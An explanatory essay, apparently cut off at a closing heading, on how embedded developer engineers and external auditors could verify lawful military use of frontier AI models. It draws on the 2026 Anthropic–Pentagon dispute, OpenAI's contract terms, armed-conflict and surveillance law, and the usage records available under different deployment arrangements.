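# Embedded developers and external auditors as checks on the lawful use of military AI

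## Military AI contracts and the people who can check them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The United States military uses frontier models, including on classified networks. Some developers have set red lines, which are uses they say they will not allow, such as mass domestic surveillance. Military officials answer that the law already sets the limits and that they will obey it. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces can see enough to tell whether the military stays within either set of limits.

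OpenAI proposes to fill part of that gap with its own embedded engineers. An embedded engineer, or "forward-deployed engineer" as companies often say, is an AI developer's employee who holds a security clearance and works alongside military users. Another option is an auditor whom neither the company nor the military controls. Comparing the two requires knowing what the military does with the models, how secrecy rules limit what each person may see, and how a contract dispute in 2025 and 2026 made the lawful use of military AI a public issue.

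### What the models do and how they arrive

Much of the military's use of AI is office work. In December 2025 the Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, though only Congress can change its official name.) The portal began with Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive data but not classified data. Its version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official describes an edict that subordinates must run every product through AI at least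 once before bringing it in.

On classified networks, models are used for work closer to combat. Intelligence analysts can use a model to summarise reports they would never have time to read in full, and planning staffs can use one to draft and compare courses of action. In targeting, a model can search reports and sensor data and propose people or places to strike, for a human to accept or reject. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, helps military staff find and rank possible targets, among other things. Claude ran inside it until the Pentagon switched to other models in 2026.

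A developer can contract with the military directly, or license its model to a cloud host that runs it on servers the government has approved for classified work. It can also go through an integrator, such as Palantir, which builds the model into a larger system and sells the whole. These routes can overlap. Anthropic held its own Pentagon contract while military users also reached Claude through Palantir. The route matters for checking because it largely determines who holds the usage record, the log of who used the model, what they asked, what it answered and which tools it used.

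### Secrecy and oversight

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive secret information up to a stated level. American clearances run from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret. Under Executive Order 13526, the main American order on classified information, a cleared person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that the person may see only the secret information that an assigned task requires. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who is assigned to repair a logistics tool is not entitled to read the strike plans that another team is drafting with the same model. Government officials decide what the task requires, so the organisation that an engineer might want to check also controls what the engineer can read.

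A classified network is a computer network that a government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. A developer's staff need a security clearance to log in to one, and those who have clearance cannot take the records back to the office to discuss with colleagues.

Internal oversight is checking by people who work for the developer or for the military organisation that uses the model, such as embedded engineers and a military command's own lawyers. External audit is checking by a body that neither the developer nor the military user controls, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal departments for Congress. An inspector general falls somewhere between the two, as a watchdog who works inside a US department but has legal guarantees of independence.

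These terms describe who controls the checker, but they do not determine how much the checker can see. An embedded engineer may work beside the operator and still lack permission to open a file that an outside auditor may have a legal right to demand a year later.

### The contracts and the break with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and it says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it has supported the military since June 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

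Claude came with a usage policy that listed what customers were not allowed to do with it. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the policy's restrictions on military work and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of these restrictions. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, it kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not believe that Claude was safe for either.

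The demand became general policy in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy memo directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports the directive from a later court opinion. This standard, also worded as "all lawful purposes", lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says. If a contract adopts it without adding other restrictions, the law is the only limit left, and anyone checking the military's conduct has to check it against the law.

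The Pentagon pressed all four developers to accept the same standard. A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of Anthropic's two exceptions were too unclear to work with. The official argued that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude block one unexpectedly. By then, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for Pentagon work on unclassified systems. The official claimed that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work.

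The dispute sharpened over the raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Palantir. According to the official, an Anthropic executive then contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. The accounts conflict, but neither indicates that Anthropic could check for itself how the military had used its model.

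On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, its exceptions for these two uses had not affected any government mission.

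The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the company's supply-chain risk designation, which no other American company has received, and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The designation lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts on the ground that its products could expose the military to threats such as spying or sabotage, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

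OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani noted in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms. The military may use the models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. On 2 March the company announced extra contract language on surveillance. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

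Google reached an agreement for classified work in April, and the Pentagon made agreements with several more firms in May. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology, later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month.

Removing Claude took most of the year. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, by 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He said the Palantir work had moved months earlier and the rest would move by the end of September.

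### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. The courts have reached opposite results.

The San Francisco case concerned a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law, along with the president's order and the ban on contractors. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in full on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the rules that govern decisions by federal agencies. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" and saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".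 The government's appeal against the provisional March order was still open in October. The appeals court in San Francisco had paused it to await the outcome in Washington.

Anthropic took its Washington challenge directly to the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. The case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief, gives the government a separate power from the one at issue in San Francisco. On 25 September a panel ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind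 of risk that justifies a blacklisting (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling, which ABC News described as still in effect on the day of the Washington decision, forbids the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

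The disagreement between Katsas and Henderson also matters for developers other than Anthropic. Any developer that checks how the military uses its model and can cut off a use that breaks the rules can also interrupt an operation. Katsas treated that ability as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust a supplier. But Henderson did not think the law allowed that inference when the supplier had been open about its terms.

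### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI presents its agreement as stronger than Anthropic's original contract. It argues that other developers loosened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which amount to a customer's promise. OpenAI says it will run the models only in the cloud and keep control of its safety stack, the technical safeguards around a model, including its safety training, monitoring and access controls. The stack includes classifiers, programs that label a request or an answer, for example as a possible rule violation. Cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says the deployment architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

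In OpenAI's announcement, "independently" can only mean independently of the Pentagon. OpenAI would be checking how its own customer uses its product, which is internal oversight, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the contract. The claim could still be true, because a company that has staked its reputation on three red lines also has reason to look for breaches, and its engineers know the model better than any auditor could. But the announcement does not specify which records the cleared staff may read, or what being "in the loop" allows them to do.

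It is also unclear how well the classifiers can detect unlawful use. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a certain person in Ohio has written in the past year. A classifier can flag the request, but whether the request is unlawful may depend on who the person is, how the government got the messages and what legal authority the analyst is acting under. The request may not include any of this information. What would an OpenAI engineer, or anyone else, need to verify that the military is using the model lawfully?

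## Turning "lawful use" into questions that evidence can answer

Usage records aren't labeled "lawful" or "unlawful", so a checker has to break the question of whether a use was lawful into smaller ones that evidence can settle, such as who approved a strike, where a dataset came from, or why an analyst searched it. Usually an official or a military lawyer has already had to decide the matter and has left some paperwork that the checker can start from.

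Checking whether a use was lawful means establishing what people did and deciding whether the law allows it. Embedded engineers are well placed to do the first. If someone ran 4,000 names through a model, an engineer with the logs can confirm the number of names, the account and the tools the model used. The second needs a lawyer, sometimes one who has read secret government legal opinions, so a developer could get every fact right and still not know whether its customer had broken the law.

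### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon calls the law of war, limits how armed forces fight. The Pentagon sets out its understanding of that law in a long Law of War Manual. Ney (2020), the Pentagon's general counsel at the time, sent the whole department a short overview based on the manual in *Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program*.

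Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, and may not target civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Suppose a model reads intercepted messages and proposes a house as an enemy command post. The checker would want to know which messages the model relied on, how old they were, and whether an analyst confirmed the finding from another source. Later evidence that the house held only a family would not by itself prove a violation, because the legal test depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time of the decision. The checker therefore needs the intelligence file as it stood that day.

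Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects, but the law sets no ratio between the two. Planners often estimate civilian casualties before a strike, and a checker can find out what the estimate was, whether a model produced it, and whether anyone revised it when new information came in. The checker cannot determine from logs whether six expected deaths were too many for one ammunition store, because that is a matter of judgement. But an estimate of zero for an occupied apartment block would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong.

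Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target, choosing a time or weapon that spares civilians, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be civilian. The time between a model's proposal and a human's approval is useful evidence of whether they did, and a checker with the right logs can measure it. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points to Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target. A fast approval can still be lawful, for instance if analysts had already studied the same site for weeks.

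The commander makes these decisions with advice from a judge advocate, the American term for a uniformed lawyer. Most of the evidence is therefore in the target file, the casualty estimate and the strike order. The conversation with the model is one part of the record, and it may not be relevant if the commander set the model's suggestion aside and relied on a drone feed.

### Weapons policy and legal reviews

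The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Emil Michael, who holds the research post, also took part in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. A checker with access can quite easily find out whether these officials signed.

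Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are certain supervised defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) now requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The same act added legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on lethal autonomous weapons.

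Directive 3000.09's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters a great deal for frontier models. A weapon system can identify and rank potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which to engage. A language model that ranks buildings for a strike planner would usually fall under this exemption. If the model is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not apply to it. The directive is therefore directly relevant to OpenAI's red line about autonomous weapons but much less relevant to the targeting support that models already provide. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire from both autonomous weapons and "AI-enabled decision support systems".

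Even where the directive applies, its central standard is hard to test. It requires that a weapon's design let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and circumstance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer. A checker can confirm that three officials found the level of judgment appropriate, but has no outside standard for deciding whether they were right.

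The public knows little about how the Pentagon applies the policy. Around the time of the 2023 revision, an official statement reported by Breaking Defense implied that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, either because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department discloses little about which weapons go through the process.

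The rules may also have changed already, or be about to. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have adopted a new one without publishing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Anyone checking a use of AI in a weapon will now have to establish which version was in force at the time.

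In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels" and adds requirements for human supervision and a way to stop the system. The record-keeping requirement would help a checker more than a better definition, because nobody can apply any definition to a particular strike without the records.

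New weapons also need a legal review, in which a military lawyer examines whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) assigns this work to the National Security Law Division of the Judge Advocate General's office, or to another office that the Judge Advocate General designates. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5145.01* (2013) makes the Pentagon's general counsel responsible for guidance on significant legal issues in such reviews. For an autonomous weapon that requires senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before the weapon enters service.

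These reviews assess a weapon and its intended use, so a favourable review does not make every later strike lawful. A general-purpose model that the military bought for drafting memos may never have been reviewed, because nobody acquired it as a weapon. If staff later connect the model to a targeting system, a checker should ask whether a lawyer reviewed that modification and which version of the model the review covered. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Michael says that the leading model changes every month, so replacing one model with another could often raise the question of whether a new review is needed.

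### Surveillance law

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant before a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a court that meets in secret and approves intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence gathering that FISA does not cover.

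Under these rules, the government can lawfully hold a message that it could not lawfully seek out. Astral Codex Ten summarises the position roughly as follows: agencies may not set out to collect Americans' data in bulk, but they may keep what they obtain "incidentally" while pursuing foreign targets, and then search it for a particular person. The checker therefore has to find out whether the data belongs to a "U.S. person" (in most cases a citizen or permanent resident), how the government got it, and why someone searched it.

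Data that the government buys is the most disputed category. Data brokers sell location histories and browsing records from ordinary phones and computers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data.

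The mass analysis of purchased data is better described as legally untested than as legal, which is how Astral Codex Ten treats it except for some phone location records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but Laperruque points out that no independent court has ruled on whether it can buy similar data instead. The practical harm used to be limited because no agency could afford enough analysts to read everything it could buy. But a language model can search millions of messages for signs of dissent, even when none contains a name or keyword an analyst would have thought to look for.

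The table below sets out the deciding fact under each body of rules, the person who decides, and the record a checker would need.

| Rule | Deciding fact | Who decides | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the commander had good reason to believe the target was | Commander, with a judge advocate's advice | Target file and the intelligence behind it |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm, weighed against expected military advantage | Commander, with a judge advocate's advice | Casualty estimate and strike approval |
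| Precautions | What staff did to verify the target and reduce harm, and what else was feasible | Planners and commander | Planning notes, approval times and any warnings |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further operator input | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs; deputy secretary for waivers | Senior approval, written exemption or waiver |
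| Weapons legal review | Whether the weapon is lawful in its intended use | Authorised military lawyer | Written legal review |
| FISA | Who the target is, where the target is and how the government collects the data | FISA court, which approves general procedures under Section 702 and individual orders elsewhere | Court order or certification, and search log |
| Executive Order 12333 | Whether the search has a valid intelligence purpose and whether it seeks out Americans | Agency officials and lawyers, under rules the attorney general approves | Tasking order, approvals and reason for each search |
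| Fourth Amendment, applied to bought data | What the data reveals and how the seller and the government got it | Agency lawyers, since no court has ruled on the purchases | Purchase contract and legal opinion |

### When the legal reasoning is secret

A checker who obtains every record in the table can still get stuck on the second task. Laperruque writes that members of Congress have asked for years how purchases of commercial data comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that the executive branch has never publicly disclosed its reasoning. Courts rarely answer such questions either, because people who suspect that the government has watched them often cannot prove it, and judges have tended to refuse their cases for lack of standing, meaning a demonstrated personal injury that entitles them to sue.

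Government lawyers can approve a programme on unsound legal grounds. After the attacks of September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, wrote memos concluding that the government could conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated the memos as the law until the government withdrew them as unsound. An engineer who asked before then whether government lawyers had approved the surveillance programme would have been told, correctly, that they had.

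The same difficulty arises with the use of force. Nobody disputes that American forces have struck boats in the Caribbean. Laperruque cites the strikes to show the danger of letting the executive alone judge whether its actions are legal, since a large body of legal analysis holds that the strikes are unlawful. Even a perfect log of every model query behind them would not settle whether they were lawful.

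NSPM-11 does little to help. It prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" without specifying which activities are unlawful. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Some violations are easier to establish because they break rules that the government itself accepts. If an autonomous weapon enters service without a required approval or waiver, or an analyst searches for an American without the reason that agency rules require, a careful checker can report a breach without seeing a secret memo. Other findings should be conditional, stating what the military did, the basis on which its lawyers approved it, and that no court has tested whether the lawyers were right.

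### The wording of OpenAI's contract

The disagreement over purchased data was also central to the Anthropic dispute. According to New York Times reporting relayed by Transformer, Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and browsing data. Anthropic would let the NSA use its models on material the agency had collected under FISA, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use them on the commercial data. Michael later said that Anthropic had wanted to keep the department from using any public database. This history makes it important to know what OpenAI's contract prohibits that the law does not.

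OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon. The opening clause allows use for "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and later clauses add limits. One bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ban is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which has no such condition. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the clause forbids nothing that the Pentagon's own policy allows. OpenAI's answer relies partly on technical limits. It runs the model only in the cloud, and it believes that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten replies that software in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does.

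The surveillance clause in the February text bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. Transformer argues that even a weak constraint could make monitoring "constrained". Data that anyone can buy might not count as "private information" either. An OpenAI spokesperson interpreted the clause more broadly, telling The Verge that it prevents the collection or analysis of Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that this explanation also contained many qualifying words.

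OpenAI staff also struggled at first to explain how the contract dealt with purchased data. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data in bulk. The Defense Intelligence Agency's statement to Congress contradicts this. Mulligan later conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but still insisted that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that both sides understood the contract to rule out bulk analysis, but he could not identify the clause that did so.

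On 2 March OpenAI announced new language that addressed some of this criticism. The new language bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also put on record that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

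Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The digital rights group EFF observed that the government has long described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental, and therefore unintentional. Laperruque gives the example of U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of those users were American, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking any of them. Special Operations Command is a military command, so the exclusion of intelligence agencies would not obviously cover it.

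The new clause thus appears strongest against an analyst who looks up one American's phone. It is weaker against software that searches millions of phones for someone else, although that is much closer to what most people mean by mass surveillance. Compliance also depends partly on the user's intention, and a usage record may contain no evidence of it.

"Surveillance" is another difficult word. Laperruque writes that the government applies it to collecting data but not to searching data it already holds. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials instead call the search "collecting" and call building the database "gathering". Astral Codex Ten cites a director of national intelligence who denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Both accounts make it risky to assume that the Pentagon uses these words in their everyday sense. The contract's reference to the "use"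 of commercial data suggests that searches count. But OpenAI has not published definitions of "tracking" or "monitoring", and the laws the contract cites generally do not define them.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" also allows two readings. It could mean that the ban on domestic surveillance complies with the law but may go further, or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits, in which case the clause would add very little. EFF fears the second reading because the government has interpreted applicable law to permit mass surveillance before.

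OpenAI also argues that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits on its models. The published text only partly supports this. One sentence cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but that sentence concerns testing. The clause about human control refers to "Department policy" and the opening clause refers to "applicable law", both without a date. The years attached to FISA and the National Security Act are the years Congress passed them, and Congress has amended both since. Mulligan said that OpenAI meant the law as it stood at signing. The lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted considered this a highly unusual interpretation and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

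NSPM-11 made the disagreement matter in practice within four months. If a new directive relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI can point to the 2023 version and the Pentagon to its current policy. Freezing the law would not help much with purchased data, even if OpenAI is right. The government already believed in 2021 that it needed no warrant for such data, so a contract fixed to the law of February 2026 leaves that dispute unresolved.

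Barak, writing personally in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, thinks critics have spent too much effort on the contract's wording. Barak believes a contract matters because it records a shared understanding, and that the real test will be the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI builds. Those safeguards need not catch every query, because mass surveillance takes many. Barak has a point, since even a perfect clause would protect no one if nobody monitored compliance. But monitors need to know what to look for. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about whether searching purchased data counts as "tracking", better monitoring will find more disputed searches without settling the disagreement.

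### Tracing phones in a purchased dataset

Suppose an Army analyst opens a purchased file of phone locations and asks a model to find every device that stopped at a warehouse in Laredo, Texas, on three nights. The analyst then asks where each device went during the following week. The model writes a short program, runs it and returns 212 devices with their routes.

In one version of the story, a foreign smuggling network is storing drones in the warehouse to attack a nearby base. The analyst's unit has a written order with a foreign intelligence purpose, its lawyer has approved the use of the file, and staff will delete information on Americans who have nothing to do with the plot. Under the government's view of purchased data, the search is probably lawful.

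The same trace could be requested for a different reason. A local sheriff investigating a string of burglaries might ask a friend in the unit for help. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military to enforce domestic law, and the OpenAI contract bars domestic law enforcement except where that act and other laws permit it. Without specific legal authority, the trace would probably be unlawful and a breach of contract. Or the warehouse might be where local people meet to plan protests against the troops, and an officer might want to know who attends. The trace would then threaten rights of free speech and assembly as well as privacy, even if the order is labeled "force protection".

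The file's origin can also change the answer. The locations may have come from a broker that bought them from weather apps, and the Defense Intelligence Agency believes that buying such data needs no warrant. If the government had instead demanded the same history from a phone company, the Supreme Court's 2018 decision would generally require a warrant. Both files could contain the same columns of device numbers, times and coordinates, so the model could not tell them apart.

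The request, the program and the answer are identical in every case, so a classifier could not block the sheriff's favour without also blocking the investigation of the drone plot. Barak describes a similar problem with tax audits. An AI agent might process an audit order properly without knowing that officials had picked the taxpayer for political reasons, while a human employee might work that out from the news.

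To tell the versions apart, a checker would need the order that assigned the work, the purchase contract, the lawyer's approval and a record of who received the results. The record of recipients can expose a false purpose. If the order cites a threat to the base but the list of 212 devices went to the sheriff's office, the checker has good reason to doubt the order's stated purpose.

Even the drone investigation might breach OpenAI's contract. Most of the phones at a warehouse in Texas probably belong to Americans, and the analyst deliberately traced all of them using commercial data. OpenAI could call that prohibited tracking. The Pentagon could reply that it was looking for foreign smugglers and had traced the Americans only incidentally.

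## What the developer can see under each way of running the model

The documents that would settle the Laredo case are held in different places. The order is in the unit's files, the purchase contract is with a contracting office, and the list of recipients may exist only in someone's email. The request and the answer are in the usage record, which could belong to the developer, a cloud company, an integrator or the Army itself. If the developer does not hold the record, its staff may be unable to read it, whatever clearances they have.

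### Six layers of information

A checker might need six kinds of information: the requests and answers, the tool calls and attached files, the user's identity and unit, the source of the data, the legal authorisation, and what people did with the answer.

Requests and answers are the easiest to capture. A model has to receive a request to answer it, so software running next to the model can copy both. Whoever administers the system decides whether to keep the copies and for how long.

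Tool calls are steps a model takes outside the conversation, such as searching a database, opening a file or running a program. They usually pass through the same system, but the files may not. In the Laredo example, the model wrote a program to search the location file. Only the program had to read every row, so the Army could have kept the file on its own storage. A record of the conversation would then contain the program and the 212 devices it returned, but not the other phones it searched.

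The user's identity comes from the login system, and a model can work without it. Requests often arrive with only an account number or a key, which is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. If an integrator sends the requests of 500 analysts under a single key, they all appear to the people running the model to come from one customer.

Officials record the source of the data and the legal authorisation in documents that usually predate the request. Some may be more highly classified than the network the model runs on. An analyst can paste an order number into a request, but the usage record then contains only the analyst's word that the order exists and covers the work.

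It is also hard to learn from a usage record what people did with the answer. An analyst may copy the list of devices onto a slide, read it out over the phone or decide that it is useless. The exception is a step that the model takes itself. If an AI agent emails the list to the sheriff, the email is a tool call and should appear in the log. As the military hands more work to agents, usage records will show more of the consequences, though a commander's decision to strike would still be recorded elsewhere.

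Information can also reach a developer's software without reaching its staff. For example, a classifier can score every request on a classified server and write the scores to a disk that none of the developer's employees may open. The scores might help block requests, but the developer can't use them to verify anything if its staff never see them.

### Four ways of running a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the service, as OpenAI does with the public version of ChatGPT. The developer controls the servers, and its engineers decide what to log. They can see each request, the account that sent it, the answer and most tool calls. Contracts often limit what the developer can see. A business customer may insist that the developer delete requests immediately, or that staff open them only to investigate abuse. On a classified network, only cleared staff could log in, and they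 could not take the logs back to the office.

A developer can instead supply a copy of its model to a government cloud run by a company such as Amazon Web Services. The copy consists of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the software needed to run them. The model can then run without any connection to the developer. The host maintains the machines, the customer controls the accounts, and one or the other keeps the log. The developer may learn from billing records how much the military uses the model, but those records don't show what users enter or what the model produces.

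An integrator's platform puts another company between the developer and the user. A planner might click a button marked "summarise", and the platform would combine its own instructions with 30 intelligence reports and send it all to the model. The integrator can see more than any other company involved. It may know who clicked the button, which reports went into the request, and what the planner did next on the platform, such as forwarding a target for approval. A developer that wants this information has to ask the integrator, which would normally need the customer's permission to share it.

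When the model runs on the customer's own air-gapped servers, the developer cannot see remotely how it is used. Someone brings the model in through a controlled transfer, and records leave only if the customer takes them out. A developer's employee can read the log only by visiting the site with the customer's permission. A model installed on a drone is even harder to check, because the drone may keep no log or may not come back.

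The table gives the usual position under each arrangement. A contract can widen or narrow what the developer receives.

| Layer | Developer's own cloud service | Government cloud run by a third party | Integrator's platform | Customer's air-gapped servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Yes, unless the contract limits storage or reading | Only if the host or customer shares them | Only if the integrator or customer shares them | Only on site, with permission |
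| Tool calls and attached files | Most tool calls, and files that users upload | Only if the host or customer shares them | Only if the integrator or customer shares them | Only on site, with permission |
| User's identity and unit | Account, but usually not the unit | No | No, though the integrator may know | No |
| Source of the data | Only if the request or file mentions it | No | No, though the integrator may know | No |
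| Legal authorisation | Only if the user mentions it | No | No | No |
| What people did with the answer | Only steps the model takes itself | No | No, though the integrator may see some steps | No |
| Usual holder of the usage record | Developer | Host or customer | Integrator or customer | Customer |

Real deployments often combine these arrangements. Military users reached Claude through Anthropic's partners' platforms, on servers run by a cloud provider, so Anthropic might have had to go through two other companies to see the log.

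### What Anthropic could see

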